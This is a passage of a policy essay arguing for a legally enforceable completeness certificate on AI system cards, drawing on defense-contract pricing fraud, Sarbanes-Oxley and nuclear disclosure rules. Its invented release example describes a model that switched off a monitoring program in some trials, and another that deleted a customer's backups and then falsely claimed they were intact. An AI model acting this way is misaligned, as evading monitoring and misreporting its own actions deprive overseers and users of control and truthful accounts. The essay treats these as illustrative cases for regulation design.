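The two sides agreed on a price of $618.9 million on March 27, 2013, and the Army asked for a certificate as of that day. Raytheon offered to certify the October date again, but the Army refused. Company lawyers warned that nobody should certify a later date without another sweep, which would have revealed the savings. The contracts manager refused to sign, so the manager's supervisor signed instead, without a sweep. A vice president then emailed the Army that the team had done one. The supervisor had a subordinate write an internal memo recording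 the decision. The fraud added $100.1 million to the price.

Raytheon committed the fraud despite the certificate, but the Army's insistence on a current date made the fraud much harder to pass off as an oversight. Raytheon's quarterly estimates combined actual costs with a forecast of the remaining work, so they resembled the cost sheets that Alloy Surfaces was allowed to withhold. Because Raytheon admitted fraud, no court had to decide whether the estimates were cost or pricing data.

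The other contract was for running a radar station at a remote site. In 2017 Raytheon planned to cut the generous bonuses it paid the staff there, but asked the Air Force to fund them in full. When government reviewers recommended cutting the bonuses by about $11 million, the company replied with a memo about treacherous roads and severe weather that included pictures of a tarantula and a giant hornet. Raytheon began working on its planned cuts soon after the Air Force awarded the contract. This fraud added $11.1 million, bringing the overpayment on the two contracts to $111.2 million.

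The pricing cases cost Raytheon about $575 million: a $428 million civil settlement under the False Claims Act and a $146.8 million criminal penalty. The $111.2 million in compensation counted toward the civil settlement, which also covered some double billing and many other contracts negotiated between 2009 and 2020. The Justice Department's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing* gives a larger total because it includes a separate case about bribes to a Qatari official.

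About $219 million of the $428 million was restitution. Arnold & Porter's *The High Cost of Inaccurate Cost Information* (2024) calculates that Raytheon paid about 1.95 times the restitution, well below the triple damages the law allows, because it had cooperated. Including the criminal penalty, it paid about 2.6 times the restitution. Prosecutors also cut the criminal penalty by 25 percent for cooperation and reforms, but gave no credit for voluntary disclosure because Raytheon hadn't come forward on its own.

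Raytheon also had to hire an independent monitor for three years because its new controls were not yet fully tested. The Justice Department referred the admissions to defense officials, who could start proceedings to exclude the company from federal contracts. Excluding Raytheon would be hard because it is the only manufacturer of the Patriot.

### What whistleblowers add

A former Raytheon employee, Karen Atesoglu, sued the company in April 2021. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what the government recovers, typically 15 to 30 percent. Atesoglu received $4.2 million, which was 18 percent of the $23.8 million that the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2024) attributed to the contracts in her suit, but only 1 percent of the whole settlement. She can't be credited with uncovering everything, because her suit didn't cover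 either of the contracts behind the criminal charges.

Two smaller settlements followed in 2025. Lockheed Martin agreed to pay $29.74 million over supplier data it allegedly withheld while negotiating five contracts for the F-35 fighter. According to the Justice Department's *Lockheed Martin Corporation Agrees to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*, the company had already paid the Defense Department $11.3 million for the same undisclosed data on some of those contracts. The case began with a whistleblower's suit in 2017.

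The other company, L3 Technologies, paid $62 million. The Justice Department alleges in *L3 Technologies Inc. Agrees to Pay $62,000,000* that between 2006 and 2014 the company falsely certified its costs in dozens of proposals for equipment that receives data and video from drones. Neither settlement established liability, and L3's owner told The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that it had admitted no fault.

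Together with Raytheon's, these settlements come to about $520 million, most of it from one case. Schwabe, a law firm, puts all False Claims Act recoveries for the Defense Department in fiscal 2025 at $634 million, so defective pricing accounted for most of the money recovered that year.

Whistleblowers now start most False Claims Act cases. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record 1,297 whistleblower suits that year, against 401 investigations that the government opened. Most of the money from settlements and judgments involved health care. These figures suggest that offering whistleblowers a reward brings in many cases the government would not have started itself, though they don't show how many of the suits had merit.

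Two recent rulings show the limits of this system. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one constitutional challenge to whistleblower suits but sent two others back to a lower court (Morgan Lewis, *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions*, 2026). In November another appeals court let the government end Brook Jackson's whistleblower suit despite her objections. Jackson had challenged the scientific integrity of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and the government argued that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy. Willett (2026) wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

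The vaccine case is closer to AI than Raytheon's because it concerned how a company tested its product. An AI employee who reported a hidden test result might likewise lose the suit if the administration in power thought the suit harmed the industry. Most system cards would also fall outside the False Claims Act, since the developer isn't asking the government for money. An AI law would therefore need its own reward for whistleblowers, perhaps a share of any penalty. It could also require the government to give a court its reasons publicly before dropping a case.

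### Penalties without an overcharge

Nearly every amount in the radio example is calculated from the $528,000 overcharge. Raytheon's criminal fine was also calculated from a loss, $111.2 million, which the federal sentencing guidelines multiplied by between 1.6 and 3.2 before the discount. A developer that leaves the power-station result out of its system card may not have overcharged anyone, in which case tripling the overcharge would still give zero.

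A court can still impose a penalty without a proven loss, as one did in the United Technologies fraud case, but lawmakers would need another way to set the amount.

A fixed fine is the simplest option because everyone knows the maximum in advance and nobody has to calculate a loss. But a fine large enough to worry a company with $20 billion in revenue could bankrupt a small one. SB 53 avoids that danger by capping fines at $1 million per violation, but that amount is trivial for any company large enough to be subject to them.

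Fines based on revenue scale with a company's size. At the EU's maximum of 3 percent, a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million, while one with $600 million could owe $18 million. But total revenue may have little to do with the omission. A company that earns nearly all its revenue from advertising would face a very large maximum fine even for an omission about a minor model.

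The revenue from the model in question would be a better basis. Suppose the developer needs four weeks to strengthen its safeguards after getting the power-station result. By omitting the result, it sold the model for about four weeks when it should have been fixing it. The revenue from those weeks is the closest equivalent to TINA's overcharge, and a court could double or triple it if the developer knowingly omitted the result. Free models would need a minimum fine, and the parties would argue about how long the repair should have taken.

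Making developers repay money from government contracts would fit TINA's logic well where an agency relied on the model card when it bought the model. But a developer with no government customers would owe nothing, and others might give up government work to avoid the risk, as some companies already do because of TINA.

Suspending sales pressures a developer to correct its card quickly, and the more the model earns, the more a suspension costs the developer. But it also harms customers, who may have built a hospital's records system on the model. A government that depends on the model may be as reluctant to suspend it as to exclude the only manufacturer of the Patriot. A suspension also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. It would be easier to use a narrower order that stops the developer from signing up new customers until it publishes the missing result. Regulators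 should keep full suspension for dangers that the developer hasn't fixed.

The last option is a bond, which a developer would deposit before release and forfeit if its certificate proved defective. A bond guarantees that the money is there even if a start-up fails before the case ends, but it ties up money that a small company may not have. Insurance is cheaper, and an insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer's sweep before setting a premium. However, insurers have no claims history on which to base a price, and a developer has less to fear if its insurer pays the fine. Raytheon's agreement with prosecutors barred it from seeking reimbursement of its penalty from anyone, and an AI law should likewise bar reimbursement of penalties for knowing omissions.

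A fine based on the model's revenue, with a minimum, seems the best starting point for knowing or reckless omissions. For honest omissions, the developer would still only have to make a correction at its own expense.

### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will disclose a bad result if hiding it costs more on average than it gains. The condition is:

chance of detection × chance of proof × penalty > gain from the omission

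Suppose disclosing the power-station result would delay the release by four weeks and cost the developer $40 million in profit. If auditors examine a quarter of releases and find a hidden result in half the cases where there is one, they have a 12.5 percent chance of finding this result. Whistleblowers and triggered audits might raise the chance of detection to 20 percent. Assume the regulator then has an even chance of proving its case.

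Under SB 53's cap, the average cost of hiding the result is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000, which is 400 times too small. The table shows the same calculation for other odds and for a $600 million penalty.

| Chance of detection | Chance of proof | Average cost with a $1 million penalty | Average cost with a $600 million penalty | Penalty needed to match the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | $50,000 | $30 million | $800 million |
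| 20% | 50% | $100,000 | $60 million | $400 million |
| 40% | 80% | $320,000 | $192 million | $125 million |
| 100% | 100% | $1 million | $600 million | $40 million |

A $1 million penalty would not deter this developer, even if auditors caught every omission and won every case. Two or three violations in the same card would hardly change that. The capped penalty may still deter small omissions, such as leaving out a test to save a few days of writing.

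In the third row, audits and a clear standard of proof reduce the necessary penalty from $400 million to $125 million. They are worth paying for because a court is much more likely to impose the smaller penalty.

The formula counts only the fine, but exposure does more harm than that, because customers may leave a company that hid a danger and executives may fear for their careers. The formula also ignores that penalties often arrive late. L3 settled in 2025 over conduct that allegedly ended in 2014. A company that discounts future costs at 8 percent a year would treat a $400 million fine due in ten years as $185 million today. Charging interest from the release date would largely offset this discount.

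By the same arithmetic, Raytheon's penalty may not have been large enough. If a company would have to pay 2.6 times what it gained if caught, cheating is profitable on average unless the company thinks its chance of having to pay is at least 38 percent. That calculation ignores legal fees and the cost of the monitor.

The people who sign also have different incentives from their company. A manager who gets a bonus for an on-time release may not care much about a fine that shareholders will pay years later. Raytheon had to build compliance into its bonus system. An AI developer could do the same by holding back part of the signatory's bonus until the audit period ends.

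### Defensive disclosure

Developers may object that penalties of this size would put lawyers in charge of system cards. Researchers who now volunteer an odd result or a candid doubt might stop, since every extra sentence could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Cards might also become so long, and repeat so often that tests are uncertain, that the important results would be hard to find. Staff might hesitate to look for old omissions if finding one meant reporting it.

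The objection is weaker against a duty to disclose facts than against a ban on misleading statements, because a lawyer who deleted a significant result would cause a violation. Judgments would be exempt, so a researcher could call a result worrying without risking a penalty if it turned out to be harmless. Under the Singer rule, burying a result on page 600 would not count as disclosing it. Lawyers would still make cards longer and duller, and would probably delay their publication.

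The best protection is to keep large penalties for knowing and reckless omissions and to limit what companies lose by correcting errors. Procurement law only partly does this. A contractor can correct its data without penalty before the parties agree on a price. After the award, a contractor that volunteers an error still owes the refund. The contracting officer must also discuss with DCAA whether to audit the disclosure, under DFARS 215.407-1, *Defective certified cost or pricing data*. An audit may cover only the affected costs or the whole price. The Justice Department also reduces False Claims Act damages and penalties for some companies that report themselves, but companies can't know the size of the reduction in advance.

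An AI law could offer a clearer safe harbor. A developer that discovered an honest omission would owe no penalty if it published the missing information within ten working days and before a regulator, journalist or whistleblower raised the matter. Without the second condition, a developer could wait to see whether anyone noticed.

Omissions made knowingly need a different rule. If a confession canceled the whole penalty, the developer could hide the power-station result, release the model on time, keep the $40 million and confess a month later. The penalty after a confession must therefore be larger than the gain. It must also be smaller than the average cost of staying silent, or nobody would confess. With a $600 million penalty and the odds in the table's second row, silence costs $60 million on average, so a $50 million penalty after a confession would satisfy both conditions.

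If the penalty is capped at $1 million, a developer that stays silent pays $100,000 on average. Any penalty low enough to persuade it to confess would therefore leave it almost all of its $40 million. A safe harbor for deliberate omissions can work only if the ordinary penalty is large enough to deter them.

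## Does certification improve reporting? Evidence from three fields

A penalty is only useful if it changes what companies disclose. The ideal test would put the same disclosure duty on two similar groups of companies, make only one group certify its statements and accept liability for them, and then audit both. Nobody appears to have run this test. DCAA's savings figures can't replace it because they don't include uncertified contracts for comparison. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from military spare parts, company accounts and nuclear power.

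### Spare parts bought without certified data

TransDigm is often the only manufacturer of the aircraft parts it sells, and it sets prices by what customers will pay. The Pentagon usually orders a few parts at a time, which keeps most of the contracts below TINA's threshold. The Pentagon's inspector general obtained TransDigm's cost figures after the sales and calculated its profit for two reports, *Review of Parts Purchased From TransDigm Group, Inc* (2019) and *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021). The inspector general treated any profit above 15 percent of cost as excess.

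| | 2019 review | 2021 review |
|---|---|---|
| Period of purchases | January 2015 to January 2017 | January 2017 to June 2019 |
| Parts | 47 | 107 |
| Contracts | 113, worth $29.7 million | 153, worth $38.3 million |
| Contracts that required certified data | 1 of the 47 examined closely | None |
| Contracts with excess profit | 112 | 150 |
| Total excess profit | $16.1 million | $20.8 million |

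The only contract in the 2019 review with certified data was also the only one whose profit the investigators considered reasonable, at 11 percent. Profits on the other 112 ranged from 17 to 4,451 percent. To check their 15 percent benchmark, the investigators looked at eight other contracts that had required certified data for similar types of parts, and found an average profit of 13.9 percent.

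Inside Government Contracts' *When Compliance Is Not Enough* (2019) points out that TransDigm and the officials who bought its parts had both complied with TINA. Most of the officials had compared the price with earlier government prices, which were often already inflated. In one purchase that counted as competitive, all four other bidders planned to buy the part from TransDigm.

TransDigm's chief executive, Kevin Stein, disputed the 2021 findings under oath at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Price Gouging in Military Contracts* (2022). He said the investigators had left out nearly $10 million in taxes and interest, taken their 15 percent limit from contracts in which the government bears the risk of cost overruns, and ignored an average discount of 25 percent from the commercial price of equivalent parts. He added that small orders are expensive to fill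 and that the Pentagon had bought only 13 of one coupling in five years.

Some of this is fair, and the 15 percent limit is debatable. But if the investigators had allowed the whole $10 million, about half of the excess profit would have remained. At the hearing, the committee's chairwoman also gave the example of a part that cost $189 to make and was priced at more than $7,000. It is hard to see how a different accounting method could justify that price.

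The government also had no legal claim to the excess. TransDigm refunded about $16 million in 2019, and an executive said the refund was in the company's interest and not an admission of wrongdoing, according to Defense News' *Pentagon watchdog* (2021). Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Contractor Accused of Overcharges Is Pursued by Lawmakers* reported that when the Pentagon asked for the $20.8 million in 2022, a spokesperson acknowledged that the Pentagon couldn't compel the company to pay.

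These reviews don't isolate the effect of certification, although they make certified data look very effective. The comparison group was a single contract, and the investigators did not choose the parts at random. That contract needed certified data because it was large, and large orders often get better prices anyway. Most importantly, the official who negotiated it had cost data, while most of the other officials had none, so the data might have produced the same price even if nobody had certified them.

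Testing the signature's effect would require comparing certified data with uncertified data. In the 2021 review, TransDigm gave officials uncertified data on only two of the contracts for which they requested it, and both still had excess profit, of 33 and 202 percent. Investigators later received figures that were different from the officials' and more detailed. This may mean that companies take less care over data they don't have to certify, but two contracts can't establish that. John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's head of pricing, offered another explanation at the hearing, that even officials who have the data may lack leverage over a sole supplier that refuses to lower its price.

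The reviews are better evidence that disclosure has to be compulsory. Across both samples, officials asked for cost data on 42 contracts where TransDigm was free to refuse, and received it on two. TransDigm supplied the data on the one contract where the law required it. A developer that publishes system cards voluntarily has the same freedom to refuse. A duty to disclose would remove that freedom, with or without a certificate.

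### Signed company accounts

Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a certification with every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make its statements misleading. They also certify that the accounts fairly present the company's condition, that they are responsible for its internal controls, and that they have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses in those controls.

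Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An executive who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't comply faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. If the executive does so wilfully, the maximum is $5 million and 20 years.

The section 302 certificate covers less than a TINA certificate. It covers omissions that make a statement misleading, but not silence on a subject the company has no duty to discuss. So even strong evidence that section 302 certificates work would not show that a completeness certificate would work.

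In June 2002, a few weeks before the Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission imposed a similar requirement. It ordered the chief executives and finance officers of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports, in most cases by August 14. Researchers could test whether investors learned anything new from these sworn statements by checking whether a company's share price moved when it filed one.

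Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, 2007) compared the many companies that certified their earnings numbers with the few that didn't, and found no unusual share-price reaction in either group. Investors may have already worked out which companies' accounts were doubtful.

In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2006) did find an effect among 42 bank holding companies. Shares in those that certified by the deadline rose about 0.3 to 0.6 percent more than expected on the day they certified. The gains were larger for banks whose business was harder for outsiders to assess.

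Both results could be right if an oath matters most when outsiders have the least information. That would be encouraging for AI, because a model's test results are at least as hard for outsiders to examine as a bank's loans. But Hirtle studied a single industry during a few turbulent weeks in which Congress also passed Sarbanes-Oxley. Share prices also reflect investors' beliefs about the accounts, which may have been wrong. An AI certificate that reassured people without making system cards more complete would do harm.

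*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) examined company accounts from 1987 to 2005. Managers can inflate this year's profit by choosing a convenient estimate, such as how many customers will fail to pay, or by changing the business, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The study found that manipulation of estimates increased until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions rose after the Act.

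If the Act caused both changes, it made the accounts more honest but also pushed managers toward tricks that don't require a false number. An AI developer could likewise respond to a certification requirement by changing which tests it runs, unless the law required a minimum set of tests.

The study can't show how much of the change was due to the certificates. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors, restricted the consulting they could do for the companies they audited, and required companies to assess their internal controls. Executives had also just watched Enron and WorldCom collapse after accounting frauds, which may have frightened many of them into better behavior without any new law. Nearly all public companies began certifying at about the same time, so there was no similar group without certificates to compare them with.

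Researchers have a better comparison for section 404, the part of the Act on internal controls, because it applied first to companies with at least $75 million of publicly traded shares held by outside investors. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev 2010) compared companies close to that threshold. Those that had to comply reported more cautious earnings, but their audit fees nearly doubled, and the rule reduced the market value of small companies. Executives at both groups of companies were already signing certificates, so the signature can't explain the difference in earnings. The study with the strongest design therefore supports checking a company's controls but provides little evidence about the value of a signature.

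### A completeness duty for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a completeness rule for nuclear plants, 10 CFR 50.9 (*Completeness and accuracy of information*), since 1987. The information that plant operators and licence applicants give the NRC, and the records it requires them to keep, must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Operators must also notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety, unless another rule already requires them to report it.

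The NRC has kept the duty while revising many of its other regulations. Part 53, a newer set of reactor rules, repeats it almost word for word (eCFR, *Completeness and accuracy of information*, text as of June 2026).

In 2019 the NRC applied the rule to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned power company that runs the Watts Bar plant. Between 2010 and 2015 the company told the NRC several times that its analysis showed the plant's outside electricity supply was adequate. But according to the NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2019), the analysis had not modelled a feature of the original design that quickly switches equipment from one power source to another. Modelling this feature would have shown that two transformers couldn't serve as approved backup sources in one arrangement of the plant.

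The mistake had no actual consequences, because the company never used the transformers that way. The NRC still proposed a $145,000 penalty. The agency had relied on the company's statements in granting an operating licence for one reactor and amending the licence for the other. With complete information, it would have inspected further, asked more questions or reached different conclusions. The company didn't dispute the violation. It got credit for correcting the problem but not for identifying it, since NRC inspectors had found it.

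Under TINA, a contractor that made a similar mistake would owe money only if the mistake had raised a price. The table shows the main differences, with the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates for comparison.

| | TINA | Sarbanes-Oxley certificates | 10 CFR 50.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fair prices | Reliable company reports | Public safety |
| Signature | Required, but the duty applies without it | Two named executives | The rule itself doesn't require one |
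| Later information | No general duty to report it | A new certificate with each quarterly or annual report | Notice within two working days if the operator identifies it as significant |
| Financial loss | Needed for a price reduction | Not needed for criminal penalties | Not needed |
| Strongest pressure | Triple damages, prosecution or exclusion from federal contracts | Prison | Loss of the licence |

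The risk of losing a licence probably matters more to a power company than the fine. A $145,000 penalty is small for a large company and well below even SB 53's cap. But US law lets the NRC revoke a plant's licence over a material false statement in the application, and the plant can't operate without a licence.

The threat of a shutdown also gives an operator a strong reason to hide bad news. In March 2002 workers found severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant run by FirstEnergy. The company had wilfully given incomplete and inaccurate answers to an NRC bulletin about cracks in such lids, and the NRC's *EA-05-071* concludes that this contributed to the plant continuing to operate with a leak. An NRC official later said the agency would have acted immediately to shut the plant if it had known.

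The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, but only $450,000 of that was for a group of violations that included the incomplete information, according to the agency's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005). The other $5 million was for restarting and running the plant without dealing with the leak. A nuclear subsidiary of FirstEnergy later agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and a grand jury indicted three former employees, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

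The duty to report new information also has a large gap. An operator breaks it only by failing to report something it "has identified" as significant, so an operator that never assesses a worrying result may not break that part of the rule. TINA's objective standard is stricter. An AI law that borrowed the nuclear rule should also use an objective standard, requiring developers to report whatever a prudent evaluator would have identified as significant.

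It is unclear how often operators leave things out of their reports. Morgan Lewis counts 71 escalated enforcement actions by the NRC in 2025, but these cover violations of every kind. There appears to be no study of whether the completeness rule has made operators' reports more complete.

### What the evidence supports for AI

The evidence for a compulsory duty to disclose is much stronger than the evidence for requiring a signature. TransDigm withheld cost data on nearly every contract where it had a choice, and Iliev's results suggest that checks on a company's controls can change what it reports. Nobody has shown that a certificate adds much to a duty that the law already enforces with audits. A certificate may still be worth having because it is cheap and makes a named person responsible for the search. That person may also refuse to sign, as Raytheon's contracts manager did, though the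 refusal didn't stop the fraud.

The nuclear rule is the best model for the wording of an AI duty, because it lets the regulator punish a material omission without calculating a loss or waiting for an accident. But it depends on oversight that AI lacks. The NRC has inspectors, reads what operators send it and decides whether a plant may run. No US agency licenses frontier models, so the same words in an AI law would have much less force. They would have more if a regulator could delay a release until the developer answered its questions, but this would also slow releases and give developers a stronger motive to conceal information.

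Lawmakers could also collect the missing evidence by introducing certificates in stages. All developers would have the same duty to disclose and face the same random audits, but for the first few years a lottery would decide which releases also needed a certificate. Developers would have to know the lottery result before preparing the system card, or the certificate couldn't affect how they searched for information to disclose.

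Such a trial would be slow. Suppose 40 percent of system cards without a certificate omit something significant, and a certificate halves that to 20 percent. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 80 audited releases in each group. That would take 16 years at ten random audits a year, as in the earlier staffing estimate, or four years if auditors fully examined all 40 releases each year. The trial would take longer if auditors missed some omissions, if developers also used their improved searches for releases without a certificate, or if the certificate had a smaller effect. Lawmakers would therefore probably have to decide whether to keep the certificate before they knew how well it worked.

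## A draft certificate for a system card, tested on an invented release

A completeness certificate is worth little unless someone can enforce it. A government agency could demand one when it buys a model, a legislature could require one from every frontier developer, or customers, insurers and outside testers could ask for one in a contract.

| Route | Who must comply | Who can sue | Main obstacles |
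|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing term | Companies that sell language models to agencies | The government, and whistleblowers if the certificate is knowingly false | Limits on special terms for commercial products, and sellers that didn't develop the model |
| Statute | Every developer the law covers | Usually an attorney general | Federal pre-emption of state laws, and the First Amendment |
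| Private contract | The developer that signs it | The other party | Weak bargaining power, and the need to prove a loss |

### Government purchasing

US agencies already ask AI companies for system cards. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued a memo, M-26-04, to carry out President Trump's order against buying ideologically biased models. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) lists what agencies must request, including a model, system or data card that summarises the training process, the risks identified and the model's benchmark scores. No item on the list requires the seller to state that it has left nothing out.

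The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, and its own clause for language models took effect on October 19, 2026. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), contractors must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, and agencies can run their own tests and suspend use at any time. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that contractors must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours and that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. GSA could add a completeness certificate to these terms in one paragraph.

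But the company that signs the contract often didn't develop the model. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. It gets its model through a click-through agreement that it can't negotiate, so it can't know what the developer left out of the card. The developer would have to sign the certificate, and the reseller would pass it on.

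A knowingly false certificate could lead to a suit under the False Claims Act. The budget office told agencies to identify which transparency requirements are "material to eligibility and payment", and Baker Botts warned that every invoice from a company that didn't comply might then count as a false claim. But an agency can't make a requirement material just by labeling it that way. Under the Supreme Court's 2016 *Escobar* decision, materiality depends mainly on whether the government would have refused to pay if it had known the truth. In a later case, a court found a violation immaterial because the government had known about it and kept buying. An agency that routinely renewed contracts with developers whose cards disclosed little would weaken its own case, much as the Air Force did by not reading Pratt's data.

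TINA's commercial exemption wouldn't directly block a safety certificate, because the certificate doesn't concern price. However, the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 discourages agencies from imposing special terms when they buy commercial products, which include most frontier models. GSA's June draft exempted language models embedded in a "common commercial product". The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, pointed out that this might exempt ChatGPT while covering a specialised medical model. The final clause avoids that result by making coverage depend on whether language-model functions are a material feature of the product.

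Other gaps remain. The budget office's memo doesn't apply to national security systems or to models under free open-source licences, and it expires in December 2027. After a termination for cause, GSA capped what a contractor owes for removing a model at 25 percent of the affected order, or $500,000 on a $2 million order. GSA can also rescind its clause without going to Congress, and the March draft would have barred AI systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. So a later administration could presumably drop a safety certificate just as easily.

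### A statute and its limits

A statute could cover every frontier developer, including those that don't sell to the government, and could create the audits and penalties that a purchasing clause lacks. At least one state is hiring for this kind of work. Crowell & Moring reports that in November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws.

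Congress could override a state certificate, though. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), a model federal bill, would do so. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier research over three years would have to publish their safety frameworks, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce this. In return, for three years states couldn't impose new duties on developers to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations or safety assessments. That ban would almost certainly cover a state completeness certificate. The bill wouldn't replace the certificate, because it requires developers to publish a framework but not to report each model's test results. If Congress takes up a bill with the same ban, that bill should include its own completeness duty.

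The First Amendment limits what a government can force a company to say. Courts usually accept laws that require companies to give customers factual, uncontroversial information about a product, but they are much stricter about compelled opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law that made large platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A federal appeals court held that this reporting requirement was probably unconstitutional because it forced companies to speak on contested political questions. California later agreed not to enforce the requirement.

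Elon Musk's company xAI has had less success against a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, reasoning that consumers could use the information to assess a model's quality and reliability. The judge didn't decide whether the law was constitutional, and xAI was appealing the ruling in June, according to Pao and colleagues.

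A certificate that covers only facts looks more like the training-data law than the law X challenged. The developer would have to disclose how many answers its graders marked as dangerous, but could still argue that the risk was low. A requirement to publish staff warnings is more vulnerable to challenge, because the developer might disagree with them. It would be safer to publish what the employee observed and send the full message only to officials. Developers could also argue that customers who use a model to write emails learn little about its quality from a bioweapons test. The xAI ruling doesn't address that argument, and a court might find it persuasive.

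### Private contracts

A contract can require a certificate without legislation and raises no First Amendment problem. Most customers have to accept the developer's standard terms, but a large bank might be able to negotiate a certificate. If the certificate proved false, the bank would generally have to show what the omission had cost it, and US courts usually refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above the likely loss.

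An insurer has more power, because it could demand the certificate with the application for cover and might be able to cancel the policy if the developer had hidden a material result. An outside tester could also require a certificate before taking part, but its main sanction would be to stop working with the developer.

A voluntary certificate would have more legal force if the developer published it. Pao and colleagues advise companies to look for words like "all" and "every" in their public statements, because such words can turn a general message into a claim that a court can test. A completeness certificate has to use such a word. If a developer certified that it had disclosed every safety-relevant fact but had left one out, the certificate would be false, and the developer could no longer defend the omission as mere silence. California could sue under SB 53 if the false statement concerned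 catastrophic risk, and investors could bring a case like the one against Cruise. Developers' lawyers would see these risks, so few developers would publish a certificate unless someone with bargaining power insisted.

A statute is the best route because a developer can't avoid it by choosing its customers. A federal statute would be better than a state one, which Congress could pre-empt by accident. But California already has a law to build on, SB 53, so the example below assumes that the state has added the certificate to it, along with the audits and the revenue-based penalty proposed earlier.

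### The draft

The statute would contain the definition of a safety-relevant fact drafted earlier, so the certificate itself can be short:

> I ordered every team to search its files and had the power to delay this release. To the best of my knowledge and belief, the system card for [model and version] discloses every safety-relevant fact that [company] held at [time] on [date], apart from material it lists as withheld. For that material, the card gives the subject, the reason and the officials who have seen it in full. It also lists tests still under way, with expected finish dates, and tests we skipped although our framework, our previous card or a written proposal included them. We ran every legally required test. We will publish significant facts that we missed or learn later within ten working days, and certify any substantial update before releasing it.
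>
> [Name, title, date of signing]

The blank for the version should contain a cryptographic hash of the model's files. The blank for the time matters because a company may receive test results on the morning of a release.

SB 53 already requires developers to describe what they redact and why. Under the draft certificate, they would also identify the officials who have seen the full text. Those officials would receive any hazardous details in later corrections.

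The statute needs to define "substantial update," and GSA's drafts show how a definition can go wrong. The June draft defined a material change as any modification that "could affect" the system's trustworthiness, security or operation. The Association for Competitive Technology objected that almost any software change could do that, and that companies make many such changes a day. GSA's final wording covers changes that materially weaken safeguards or make the model's outputs worse. That is better, but it would miss an update that made a model much more skilled at hacking without changing its safeguards. The statute should also count any update that significantly raises a model's score on a required test of dangerous abilities.

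Ball would give developers acting in good faith 30 days to correct minor or technical defects. That is reasonable for a wrong date or a broken link, but a missing test result should have the shorter deadline.

### An invented release

Fellmere, an invented California company with more than $500 million in revenue, releases a model called Heron 2 on March 9, 2027. The chief operating officer signs the certificate.

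| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2 | Graders have marked 180 of 300 answers, chosen at random, from a hazardous-biology test with the safeguards off. They class 40 of the 180, or 22 percent, as serious help. Fellmere's own limit is 20 percent. A manager who has seen the count moves the graders to another project until after the release. |
| Thursday, March 4 | An outside tester emails the safety team a draft report. An earlier version of Heron 2 switched off a monitoring program in 3 of 50 trials. |
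| Friday, March 5 | An engineer writes in a product team's chat that the biology filter let through 4 of 20 dangerous requests in Finnish, and asks for a delay. |
| Tuesday, March 9 | Fellmere certifies its card as of 9 a.m. and releases the model an hour later. The card rates biological risk as low and mentions none of these findings. |
| Friday, March 19 | A customer reports that Heron 2 deleted the customer's backups and then claimed they were intact. Fellmere reproduces the failure that day. |

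### The half-graded biology test

The certificate is defective because Fellmere had the count of 40 out of 180 on March 9, and 22 percent would be significant if later grading confirmed it. The manager's decision to postpone the rest of the grading also belonged in the card. Fellmere could have disclosed both in a few lines by giving the count, the limit and the date it expected to finish grading. It would have listed the questions and answers as withheld and named the officials who had them.

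Auditors would probably find this omission in the short check that every release gets, because the test would appear in the computing log but not in the card. If they checked before the release, Fellmere could correct the card without penalty. Otherwise, the state would have to prove that Fellmere had the count at 9 a.m. on March 9, that a prudent evaluator would have considered it significant, and, for a penalty, that the omission was knowing or reckless. The manager's knowledge would count as the company's. The state wouldn't have to find anyone who had relied on the card.

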